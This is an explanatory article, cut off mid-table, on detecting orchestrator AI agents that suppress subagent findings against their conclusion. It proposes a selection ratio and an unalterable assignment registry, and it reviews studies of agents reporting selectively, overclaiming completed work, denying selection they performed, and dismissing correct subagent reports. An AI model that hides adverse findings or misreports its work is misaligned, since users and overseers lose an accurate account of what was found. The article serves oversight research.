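# Detecting when an orchestrator agent suppresses its subagents' findings

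## What selective aggregation is

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Many products now let one agent, called the root agent or orchestrator, split a task into assignments and give each one to a subagent. The orchestrator then reads the subagents' reports and writes the final report for the user. Willison (2026) noted on his blog in March that coding agents widely supported this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot's figure of up to 300 subagents for its Kimi K2.6 system.

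Selective aggregation occurs when a root agent combines subagent reports so that a finding's chance of inclusion depends on which conclusion it supports, not just on its quality and relevance. Because the root agent writes the only account of the subagents' work, it can leave out findings that undermine its conclusion. Medical researchers study the equivalent problem in their field as publication bias, the tendency for studies to be published or not depending on their results.

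### From assignment to final report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the whole sequence for one product. The lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context (the text it can take into account at once) beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs more research. If it does, it can create more subagents or change its plan. Once it has enough, it passes the findings to a separate agent that adds citations, and the user receives the result.

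Zhang breaks an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Selective aggregation happens when the orchestrator combines the results, though it can also bias the outcome by stopping before some of the reports exist.

The user normally sees only the end result of this process. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a subagent returns only its final message, not its tool calls or intermediate results. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* warns developers that the parent agent may then summarise that message unless they instruct it to pass the text on verbatim. The interface can also leave out the subagents' text, as in the sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Multi-agent*, which shows the user the root agent's text and sends the subagents' text to a log. Codex,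 OpenAI's coding agent, waits for all the results it requested and returns one consolidated response. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a command for opening a single subagent's thread, but the user has to think to use it.

Orchestrators are designed to leave things out. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that the real value of a subagent is what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Failed approaches, repeated file reads and noisy reasoning should stay with the subagent, since every token in that context competes for the orchestrator's attention. His evidence comes from a handful of his own coding sessions, and he calls the view a belief, but the logic is hard to fault because a root agent that carried everything forward would defeat the purpose of delegating. An omission therefore does not by itself prove suppression, and a test for suppression has to look at the pattern of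 what was left out.

### An invented example

Suppose a company asks a root agent whether it is safe to move its customer records to a new database. The root agent uses twelve subagents, each of which tests the migration on its own sample of the records and compares the copy with the original. Nine find no problem, and three report lost records. In its final report, the root agent mentions only the nine clean checks and advises the company to go ahead.

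Nine checks did come back clean, so a fact-checker would find no false statements in that final report. But the reader cannot tell that there were twelve checks. The company most needed the three missing reports, because a migration that loses records in a quarter of its rehearsals is not safe. Real agents may behave this way too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites two case studies that point to selective reporting rather than invention, but adds that no study has measured the split between the two.

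### The selection ratio

A finding is a single claim in a subagent report that a checker can match against the final report. It is favourable if it supports the final report's conclusion and adverse if it counts against it. The labels depend only on that conclusion, so if the root agent had declared the migration unsafe, the nine clean checks would have been the adverse findings.

Suppose the subagents return $F$ favourable and $A$ adverse findings of equal quality, and the final report includes $f$ of the favourable and $a$ of the adverse ones. The selection ratio is the inclusion rate of the adverse findings divided by that of the favourable findings:

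$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{a/A}{f/F}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the root agent included adverse and favourable findings at the same rate. A ratio below 1 means that it included adverse findings at a lower rate, and a ratio above 1 means that it included them at a higher rate, as might happen if it emphasises every warning. In the migration example, with one finding per report, the ratio is (0/3)/(9/9), or 0. A single run gives only a coarse measurement, because with three adverse findings and all nine favourable ones included, the ratio can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Working out how often chance alone would produce a 0 requires a separate calculation.

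For comparison, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 53 trials that the FDA considered positive, 52 were published (98%), compared with 25 of the 52 that it considered negative or questionable (48%). The selection ratio is about 0.49, if the negative trials were as well run as the positive ones.

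Much of the medical literature uses odds ratios instead. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, found that statistically significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported. The two measures can differ greatly. In the antidepressant trials, the odds of publication were 52 to 1 for positive trials and 25 to 27 for the rest, which gives a selection ratio of 0.49 but an odds ratio of about 56.

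### Selection without intent

Neither definition refers to a motive. Medical usage doesn't require one either. *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* defines reporting bias as selective disclosure or withholding of information, "either intentionally or unintentionally".

The simplest cause that involves no motive is majority rule. If a root agent adopts the answer most subagents gave and then writes up the reasons for it, it leaves out the minority reports, which necessarily contradict that answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, observed something close to this in six designs of medical multi-agent system. Although nobody had told the systems to hide dissent, they often deferred to a majority count or to an agent's assigned role instead of checking the evidence, and they suppressed a correct minority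 view in about 5% of cases.

An agent's own account also does not settle whether it reported selectively. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), researchers gave agents the data from a well-known economics paper and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification. Across settings, agents sometimes selected strongly while saying that they did not. The instruction invited selection, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents do unprompted, but the mismatch between what agents said and what they did is a reason not to rely on asking them.

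Agents do not always aggregate selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents as they wrote two research papers. The agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 survey respondents thought the agent would cherry-pick results or adjust the analysis until it looked significant.

### Legitimate filtering and ordinary loss

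A root agent often has good reason to drop a report. The report may duplicate another subagent's findings, or it may be irrelevant or wrong. The sample prompt in OpenAI's guide asks the root agent to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings from three code reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the orchestrator was told to double-check its subagents' work. It caught all five cases the researchers identified in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results, and none reached the final draft.

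In the migration example, one of the three alarming reports might come from a subagent that compared the copy with an outdated original. The root agent should discard that report and preferably note why. The selection ratio accounts for this because it compares findings of equal quality.

That allowance leaves a loophole, because a root agent that looks for errors only in the unwelcome reports will find errors only there. It could find a small flaw in each of the three reports of lost records and discard them all, while accepting the nine clean checks unread. Each exclusion would be defensible, but the filtering as a whole would still be selective. Filtering is legitimate when the root agent holds both sides to the same standard, which no one can judge from the discarded reports alone.

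Selective aggregation also differs from ordinary loss, in which a root agent drops or blurs findings when summarising, whichever conclusion they support. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) compares a language model's context to a map, in that any compression into a bounded space distorts, and one agent's summary may omit distinctions that another agent needs. Suppose the root agent in the migration example had room for only eight reports and kept six of the nine clean ones and two of the three alarming ones. Both inclusion rates would be 2/3, so the selection ratio would be 1.

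Ordinary loss can still cause serious errors. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of agents discussed cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Facts dropped out during the discussions, and the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the cases. A root agent with a ratio of 1 is therefore unbiased, but its final report may still be inadequate. The distinction also affects the remedy, since more space may fix ordinary loss but gives a selective root agent no reason to include adverse findings.

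### Counterparts in science

Research on reporting bias has identified several ways unwelcome results disappear, and each has a plausible counterpart in a team of agents. The pairings below are a proposal, because no known study has applied publication-bias methods to a root agent as a whole. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| In science | In a team of agents | In the migration example |
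| :- | :- | :- |
| Unpublished study: a whole trial never reaches print | Dropped report: the final report contains nothing from one subagent | The three reports of lost records vanish |
| Omitted outcome: a paper leaves out something the trial measured | Omitted finding: the root agent uses a report but leaves out part of it | "Finished on time" survives and "40 records missing" does not |
| Spin: authors call a treatment effective despite a non-significant main result | Softened wording: the finding survives in a weaker form | Lost records become "minor discrepancies" |
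| Repeated analysis: researchers try several analyses and report the best | Repeated runs: the root agent orders the same check again until the answer suits | A check fails three times, and only the fourth, clean run counts |
| Early stopping: a trial ends once its results look good | Ending the search early: the root agent stops once it has the answer it favours | The root agent stops after nine clean checks, before the other three finish |

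The effects of these routes add up. De Vries and colleagues found that, of the 25 negative antidepressant trials that were published, ten were reported as positive after outcomes were omitted or switched between primary and secondary. Most of the others had some degree of spin. Only four papers stated unambiguously that the drug had done no better than placebo in that trial. If only a clear statement of the adverse result counts as inclusion, the inclusion rate for negative trials falls from 48% to 8%, and the selection ratio from 0.49 to about 0.08. Anyone who measures a root agent has to make the same choice about what counts as inclusion, and counting only missing reports will give the lowest estimate of suppression.

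Merging results can also hide negative findings. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) classified the 105 trials slightly differently and found that 21 of the 51 trials without a positive result had appeared only in papers that pooled several trials, compared with 2 of the 54 positive trials. Those papers rarely gave the results of individual trials. The researchers could not be certain of the intent, but said the effect holds "regardless of intent". A root agent pools results in the same way when it writes that twelve checks ran and the great majority passed, without giving the result of each check.

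A problem similar to softened wording occurs in the reports of single agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the real client program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, a much stronger claim than the test supported, and the user's next attempt hung.

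Repeated runs and early stopping are harder to catch, because the selection can happen before there is a report to omit. For example, the orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) decides when a subtask is finished and then stops any work it no longer needs. This saves money, but it can also stop a subagent before it produces an unwelcome result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) similarly notes that published scientific papers usually contain a selection of the analyses that researchers could reasonably have run.

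Subagents can also filter out findings before the root agent sees them. Anthropic describes subagents as "intelligent filters" that condense what they find, and the root agent can't suppress a finding that a subagent has already left out of its report. Similarly, in the studies that measured it, Dwan and colleagues found that researchers had never submitted 97% to 99% of the unpublished work, so journals had little chance to reject it.

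### Four levels of access

Which methods of detection are possible depends on what an investigator can see.

At Level 1, the reader sees only the final report, as an ordinary user would. One final report is weak evidence about the work behind it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A large collection of final reports is more useful. De Vries and colleagues note that psychotherapy research had no standard trial registry, but statistical tests on the published papers still suggested an excess of positive findings. Such tests could not determine whether whole studies or single outcomes were missing.

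Level 2 adds a count of the subagents. In the migration example, a reader who knew that twelve subagents had run would ask about the other three. Developers who use the system in OpenAI's guide are at this level or slightly above it. Their application receives an entry for each subagent that the root agent creates, but the messages between agents arrive encrypted. A developer who also logs the text that the subagents stream has part of what the next level requires.

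Level 3 is a full record of every assignment and every subagent report, stored where the root agent cannot alter it. With this record, an investigator can match findings one by one and calculate the selection ratio directly. The FDA's files served this purpose for antidepressants, and without them nobody could have known that the ten switched trials were negative. Current products provide much of this record. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide to agent sessions, a separate document with the same title, warns that the live event stream is not a full transcript, but developers can inspect each subagent's history in saved turns. Anthropic stores subagent transcripts in separate files. Whether a root agent could edit those files depends on the permissions the developer gives it.

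At level 4 the investigator can also rerun the root agent. Even a complete record shows only what the root agent did with the reports it received, and adverse reports may differ from favourable ones in ways that a checker fails to notice. Zhang similarly points out that logs alone cannot isolate the effect of an orchestrator's decision to create a subagent unless they cover both choices from the same starting point or the analyst adds assumptions. To supply the missing cases, an investigator can give the root agent the same twelve reports with one result reversed and see whether that report's chance of inclusion changes. Medical researchers cannot do this, because they cannot rerun a drug company's decision about whether to publish with a different result.

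## How much agents lose when they combine reports

To recognise selective aggregation, an investigator first needs to know how much a root agent loses by accident. Suppose the root agent in the migration example drops each report independently and with the same probability, whatever the report says. If that probability is 10%, all three reports of lost records will disappear in one run in a thousand, so their absence would be suspicious. If it is 50%, all three will disappear in one run in eight, so a single case would be weak evidence of suppression.

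No known study gives that probability directly. Researchers have instead measured how often final reports contain errors, how many answers go wrong after delegation, and how many facts are kept in a summary. Almost all of this work dates from 2026.

### Errors that begin with the orchestrator

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 research questions. For each sentence, a language model looked for supporting passages in the material the agent had received. A sentence without full support counted as a hallucination. A supported sentence could still fail if it relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

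Each error in a final report was traced backwards, starting with the agent that wrote the report. The error was attributed to the first agent whose sentence was not supported by that agent's own inputs. In the table, "researcher" means the subagents that write notes for the orchestrator.

| System | Orchestrator sentences with errors | Researcher sentences with errors | Final-report errors that begin at the orchestrator |
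| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 70.8% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 50.0% | 100% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator made fewer errors per sentence than the researchers did, yet most errors in the final report were traced to it. This is partly because the tracing method stops at the first failure, so if the orchestrator loses a citation, the error is attributed to it even if the claim was already unsound. Most of these errors were fairly mild. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors in final reports concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs every agent on a small open model, 95% of the final-report errors were hallucinations. All these percentages are approximate, because the automatic verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

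Current models seem to condense a single source easily but make many errors when they merge several. AI-Q's search agents made errors in 3.8% of the snippets they extracted from single documents, but in 62.0% of the sentences they wrote to summarise all the documents a query returned. The sentences went through a stricter test than the snippets, so the two rates are not directly comparable. However, MS-Agent's summaries of single documents went through the same stricter test and had an error rate of only 0.9%, although a different model wrote them.

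The method checks only the claims an agent wrote, so it misses findings the agent left out. The final report in the migration example would get a perfect score because it correctly cites its nine clean checks. In one attempted fix, Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. An orchestrator can follow that instruction by adding citations or by dropping uncited findings, and either can raise the score.

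Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored the combining step itself in *SwarmBench*. Ten models acted as orchestrators on 400 tasks, which ranged from downloading files to writing survey articles from several papers. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer alone, so everything in its answer had to come through subagents. A language model read the runs and scored each orchestrator from 0 to 100 on splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Scores for combining were the lowest overall, and they dropped most on survey writing and wide web searches, where there is most to merge.

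These marks correlated with a human annotator's at 0.73, which is good enough to rank models. They do not measure how many findings were lost, because a low mark for aggregation can result from anything from a badly organised answer to ignored evidence, and a judge model can fail to detect an omission.

### What delegation costs

Another way to estimate the loss is to give the same questions to a single agent and to an orchestrator with subagents. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Delegation* with four models and four kinds of fact: the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, national growth rates and the launch years of products. The single agent searched the web itself. The orchestrator had no search tool and received only each subagent's final answer.

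On facts that predated the models' training data, the single agent answered 77% of items correctly and the delegated set-ups 74% to 77%. On newer facts, which the models could not have remembered, the single agent scored 75% and the delegated set-ups 64% to 66%. The worst case was GPT-5 on 2025 growth rates, where its accuracy fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate every item.

Much of this loss happened before the orchestrator had anything to combine. When a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 sent a subagent to look up a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. Other answers were wrong because the orchestrator never learned that a search had failed. When a website blocked access, the single agent got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 52% to 54% when the work was delegated. Telling subagents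 to report such failures raised GPT-5's score on the 2025 growth rates from 35% to 44%, but lowered the open model gpt-oss-120b's score from 73% to 64%.

One run comes close to suppression. A subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and concluded in its reasoning, "Subagent is wrong." An orchestrator that judges reports by its existing beliefs will tend to reject those that contradict them, and if those beliefs also shape its conclusion, the result is selective aggregation.

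But orchestrators challenged only about 3% of all answers, and they challenged correct answers in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, so their objections were usually justified. They were much more likely to order the same work again, which they did for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its assignments on older growth rates. The rate alone does not show whether an orchestrator was checking honestly or rerunning the work until the answer suited it.

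Delegation sometimes improves performance. On the survey-writing task in SwarmBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.5 as an orchestrator with a pool of subagents, but 31.3 when it worked alone on the same budget. A plausible reason is that a single agent can easily find a publication year with one short search, whereas surveying several papers strains its context. The net effect of delegation is therefore a poor measure of how much a root agent drops from its subagents' reports, since the benefits of dividing the work can offset the losses.

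### Summaries of summaries

Measuring what a summary loses requires knowing what it should have contained. To make this possible, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's designer wrote a note stating all the rules in at most 300 characters, and an agent that reads this note almost always does well.

Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played once each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history did not pass through the notes. After eight players, most chains were at the level a single agent had reached after about four games.

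Two further conditions show where the loss arises. In the first, each player still received only a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the full record of all earlier games. In the second, each player received the full record and nobody wrote notes. If $M$ is the average score of the single agent, $R$ that of the ordinary chain, $C$ that of the chain whose notes came from the full record, and $F$ that of the chain that passed on the record itself, the total loss splits into three parts:

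$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first term is the loss from changing the agent, the second the loss from compressing once, and the third the loss from compressing repeatedly. For GPT-6.1-Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most points, the scores out of 5 were $M = 4.24$, $F = 4.29$, $C = 3.47$ and $R = 1.65$. Changing the agent did not lower the score. Of the total loss of 2.59 points, a single compression accounted for 0.82 and repeated compression for 1.82, or 70%. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6-Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra.

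A root agent compresses its subagents' reports once if it rereads all the originals before writing the final report. If it instead keeps a running summary and updates it as each report arrives, it compresses them repeatedly, and whatever it leaves out early will probably stay out. In GPT-6.1-Sol's notes, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Liu asked writers to record their evidence, or to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither instruction helped much. Longer notes and access to the full record did help.

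Liu's results also allow a rough check on whether the agents lost adverse findings more often than other facts. The nearest equivalent to an adverse finding in each game was a danger, meaning a rule about what ends the game. The notes omitted dangers no more often than other facts. In the games with the heaviest losses, the notes rarely stated facts of any type, and in the other games they stated every type more often. However, the agents had no conclusion to defend, so the experiment shows ordinary loss but not what a root agent does under pressure.

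The form of a report can leave out important information even when every agent is accurate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who ordered one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both will correctly answer 50%, whichever types were ordered and delivered. A root agent that receives only those two numbers can't tell whether the types match, but it could if the agents had reported the types themselves. Similarly, if the subagents in the migration example returned only "probably safe" or "probably unsafe", their reports would omit the number of missing records.

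Chu and Shen measure this reporting loss as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest expected log loss any decision-maker could achieve, where log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what happens. $P^*$ is the set of perfectly accurate probability reports, and $U$ is the evidence behind them. In the connector example, the agents lose $\log 2 - 0$, or about 0.69, which is the full uncertainty of a coin toss. They lose nothing when their observations are independent given the true answer, as with three separate sensors on one machine.

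The predicted losses matched the test results. With 60 combinations of orders and products, a method that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 right, while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60. Accuracy was also higher when the sender knew what the recipient needed. When one agent had to send entries from a table within a tight limit, without knowing which entry mattered, the recipient answered 74 of 100 questions correctly, compared with all 100 when the recipient asked first.

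Even complete delivery was not always enough. Given a full table of 1,024 entries, the model Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and needed a higher limit on reasoning to get all 25. A finding can therefore reach the root agent intact and still have no effect on the final report, simply because the root agent misread it.

### Findings that few agents share

Several studies suggest that ordinary loss falls more heavily on findings that only one or two agents hold, which would make it harder to allow for than a loss that affected all findings equally.

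Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test that psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. All four knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were split among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every episode.

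These groups had no root agent, which limits the comparison. A root agent that receives every fact in its subagents' reports is in much the same position as the single agent, which rarely failed. The danger is greater when subagents talk to each other first and report what they have agreed, because the decisive facts may never reach the root agent.

In another experiment in the same study, closer to a root agent's situation, one agent made a series of routing decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that the two problems call for opposite remedies, since an agent that becomes more suspicious of odd reports will resist a liar better but will also dismiss a lone correct witness more readily. Telling a root agent to trust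 its subagents more, or less, involves the same tradeoff.

In the medical systems that Zhu and colleagues audited, one agent combines the others' views. The systems suppressed correct minority views at an overall rate of about 5%, but the rate rose from 3.75% in the first round of combining opinions to 17% to 19% in the second and third. In one case, an agent in the role of radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles in a scan, but the system kept the answer of the two agents that had called them normal.

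Part of that rise may reflect which cases go to a second or third round, since these may be the ones on which agents disagree most. The automated auditor also raised false alarms. Medical experts checked 200 of its positive verdicts across ten types of failure and rejected 48.

In a much larger share of cases, 29%, the system gave an opinion extra weight because of the agent's assigned role, sometimes overriding the majority. For example, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the system chose the answer from the agent labelled "Radiology" instead.

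The 5% figure counts only cases in which a correct minority lost to an incorrect majority. It leaves out the incorrect minority views that the systems rightly rejected, so it is not a selection ratio. Without the inclusion rates for both sides, it is impossible to tell whether the systems treated minority views worse than majority views of the same quality.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares two groups directly, although it deals with opinions rather than findings. Researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives, and 18 models summarised the answers. A scoring model trained on human ratings then judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each person's opinion. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was as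 large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, compared with only 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups.

These differences are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48). The most useful result comes from a second definition of a minority. The researchers sorted the opinions on tariffs into positive, negative and neutral, then used a measure of text similarity to find the most unusual ones in each group. These people shared a position with many others but argued for it in an uncommon way. Their opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on average, which suggests that models neglect rare arguments, whichever side they support.

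This complicates detection, because adverse findings are often rare. A root agent that saves space by leaving out whatever only a few subagents mentioned would drop the three reports of lost records and keep the nine clean ones. Its selection ratio would be 0 even though it didn't favour any conclusion. One way to distinguish this from suppression is to check how the root agent treats rare findings that support the conclusion. Suppose that, in the invented example, a single subagent also noticed that searches ran twice as fast in the new database. If the root agent mentions this but leaves out the lost records, rarity cannot explain the omission.

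### Selection in the agent's own favour

Several studies have tested whether AI research agents make their own results look better than they are. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by such agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appears anywhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. But a number from the wrong run can make a result look better or worse, so a high rate of misattribution is not by itself evidence that agents select flattering numbers.

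Owen's InnovationEval is the stronger of the two case studies that *Beyond fabrication* cites. According to the paper, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the rules didn't allow. In the other case study, by Kirgis and colleagues, the paper says that agents did competent engineering but made little scientific progress, which is a sign of weak research rather than concealment.

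By contrast, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave up their more marketable claims, and the researchers found no cases of agents hiding results. This is the closest match to a root agent's situation because an orchestrator was combining its subagents' work. However, two papers are too few to show how often agents report against their own interest.

The two results may be compatible. The agents in InnovationEval apparently had a score to maximise, and *Inference after coding agents* found strong selection when researchers asked for the most compelling result. If this kind of pressure causes selection, root agents will select more on some tasks than on others, and a test on neutral questions could miss the problem. No study has yet varied the pressure on a root agent and counted what it left out. *Invisible Orchestrators*, despite its title, did not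 measure suppressed findings.

### How much evidence there is of suppression

Plenty of evidence shows that agents lose information when they combine reports, but very little shows that root agents drop findings because of the conclusions those findings support. The most direct examples are the orchestrator that preferred its own date for a novel and the medical systems that overruled a correct minority. The orchestrator example is a single run of a kind the researchers found to be rare, and the medical systems' behavior could result from counting votes. InnovationEval shows deliberate selection, but by agents reporting on their own experiments.

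None of these studies could have reliably detected suppression, because none reports separate inclusion rates for favourable and adverse findings of equal quality, so they don't show that suppression is rare. They also don't provide a baseline for other systems, since the measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly half, depending on the model, the task and how many times an agent has condensed the material. An investigator will have to measure ordinary loss in the system under review, which requires a copy of the subagents' original reports.

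## Keeping a record that the root agent cannot change

To detect suppression, a reviewer needs the reports themselves and a count of how many the root agent commissioned. Nine clean checks are a complete set if the root agent ordered nine, but if it ordered twelve, three are missing and may have been suppressed.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows why that number matters, using the example of a seller whose closed boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, but the buyer does not. The seller may be vague about the contents but may not lie. If a label says "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box without a label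 is empty. Once buyers think this way, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has $N$ pieces of data, together called $x$, about a product of unknown quality $\theta$. He can withhold data but cannot misreport them. Since he always has the option of disclosing everything, the report he prefers, $r(x)$, must lead the buyer to expect at least as high a quality as full disclosure would:

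$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average, $E[\theta]$. Since the right side is never smaller than the left, the two must always be equal, so the salesman conceals nothing that would change the purchase.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only $k$ of the $N$ pieces of data. The salesman then shows the $k$ most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything withheld is no better than the worst item shown. A buyer who knows $N$ can allow for this selection. Final reports are similar, because they are much shorter than the reports they are based on.

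Both results require the buyer to know what the seller could have disclosed. Milgrom states explicitly that his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case in which $N$ is random and the buyer cannot check it, but does not do so himself. A user who sees only the final report cannot check it either, since the root agent decides how many subagents to create. The theory is also a better guide to what readers should infer than to what root agents will do, because a root agent earns no commission and may not anticipate a sceptical reader.

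### When silence is ambiguous

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not affect the firm's future earnings if released. One answer is that shareholders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose, so they can mistake a manager with bad news for one with no news. Smith lists Dye's model under "probabilistic information endowment" in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

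Subagents often have nothing to disclose, because websites block them or their programs crash. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of checks return nothing and 30% of those that do return are adverse. The root agent labels every adverse check "no result". Out of 100 checks, 20 return nothing, 24 are adverse and 56 are favourable, so the final report lists 44 as "no result". The probability that any one of these hides an adverse finding is

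$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.24}{0.44} \approx 55\%$$

If the record shows that the check returned, the innocent explanation is ruled out and the probability rises to 1. The reader only needs to know whether something came back for each assignment, not the text of the subagent's report.

A selective root agent can hide adverse findings more easily when its subagents often fail. If only 2% of checks returned nothing, 94% of the "no result" entries would hide an adverse finding, but if 60% returned nothing, only 17% would. The calculation assumes the reader knows that the root agent relabels adverse checks. A reader who thought the root agent was equally likely to be honest would put the probability that a single "no result" hides an adverse finding at 37.5% instead of 55%.

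### Registering assignments in advance

Medicine deals with the same problem through trial registration. Before the first patient enrols, researchers record the trial's design and primary outcome (the main measure by which they will judge the treatment) in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication for trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. If the results of a registered trial never appear, its entry still shows that it took place. Readers can also compare the primary outcome in the paper with the one in the registry, and researchers who have done so have often found differences.

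Registration works only if it comes before the results. Researchers who register trials afterwards can choose which ones to register, just as they can choose which to publish.

For a root agent, the registry would be part of the software that runs the agents. Current products already do parts of the procedure proposed below, but no known study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Register each assignment before dispatch.** When the root agent requests a subagent, the system gives the assignment the next number in a sequence and stores its text. Only then does the subagent start. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers.
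2. **Store each report on arrival.** The system saves the subagent report before the root agent reads it, so the stored copy does not depend on the root agent's account.
3. **Log failures, cancellations and reruns.** The entry states whether the subagent crashed, ran out of time or stopped on the root agent's orders. A rerun gets a new number and a link to the original assignment.
4. **Require a disposition.** For every report, the root agent states whether it used, merged or discarded the report or ordered a rerun, and why. The system holds back the final report, or marks it as incomplete, until every report has a disposition.
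5. **Reconcile the counts.** A program checks that every assignment has an outcome and every report a disposition.

The third step matters because Stojanovska and colleagues found that reruns are common. A system that overwrote the first answer with the second would erase the evidence needed to distinguish honest checking from rerunning a test until it passes.

The fourth step relies on the root agent's own explanations, and *Inference after coding agents* gives reasons to distrust them. But a stated reason is easier to check than an unexplained omission. If the root agent writes that a subagent compared the copy with an outdated original, someone can open the subagent's report and check. The root agent should give its reason when it reads the report, before it has drafted a conclusion that it could tailor the reason to fit. It should also say what it checked in the reports it accepted. Otherwise,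 it could look for flaws only in unwelcome reports, and the record would show only good reasons for rejecting them.

The table lists the fields for one assignment in the migration example. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Who writes it | Entry |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Assignment number | System | 11 |
| Time of registration | System | 09:14:02 |
| Text of the assignment | Root agent; the system stores it before dispatch | "Migrate sample 11 and compare the copy with the original" |
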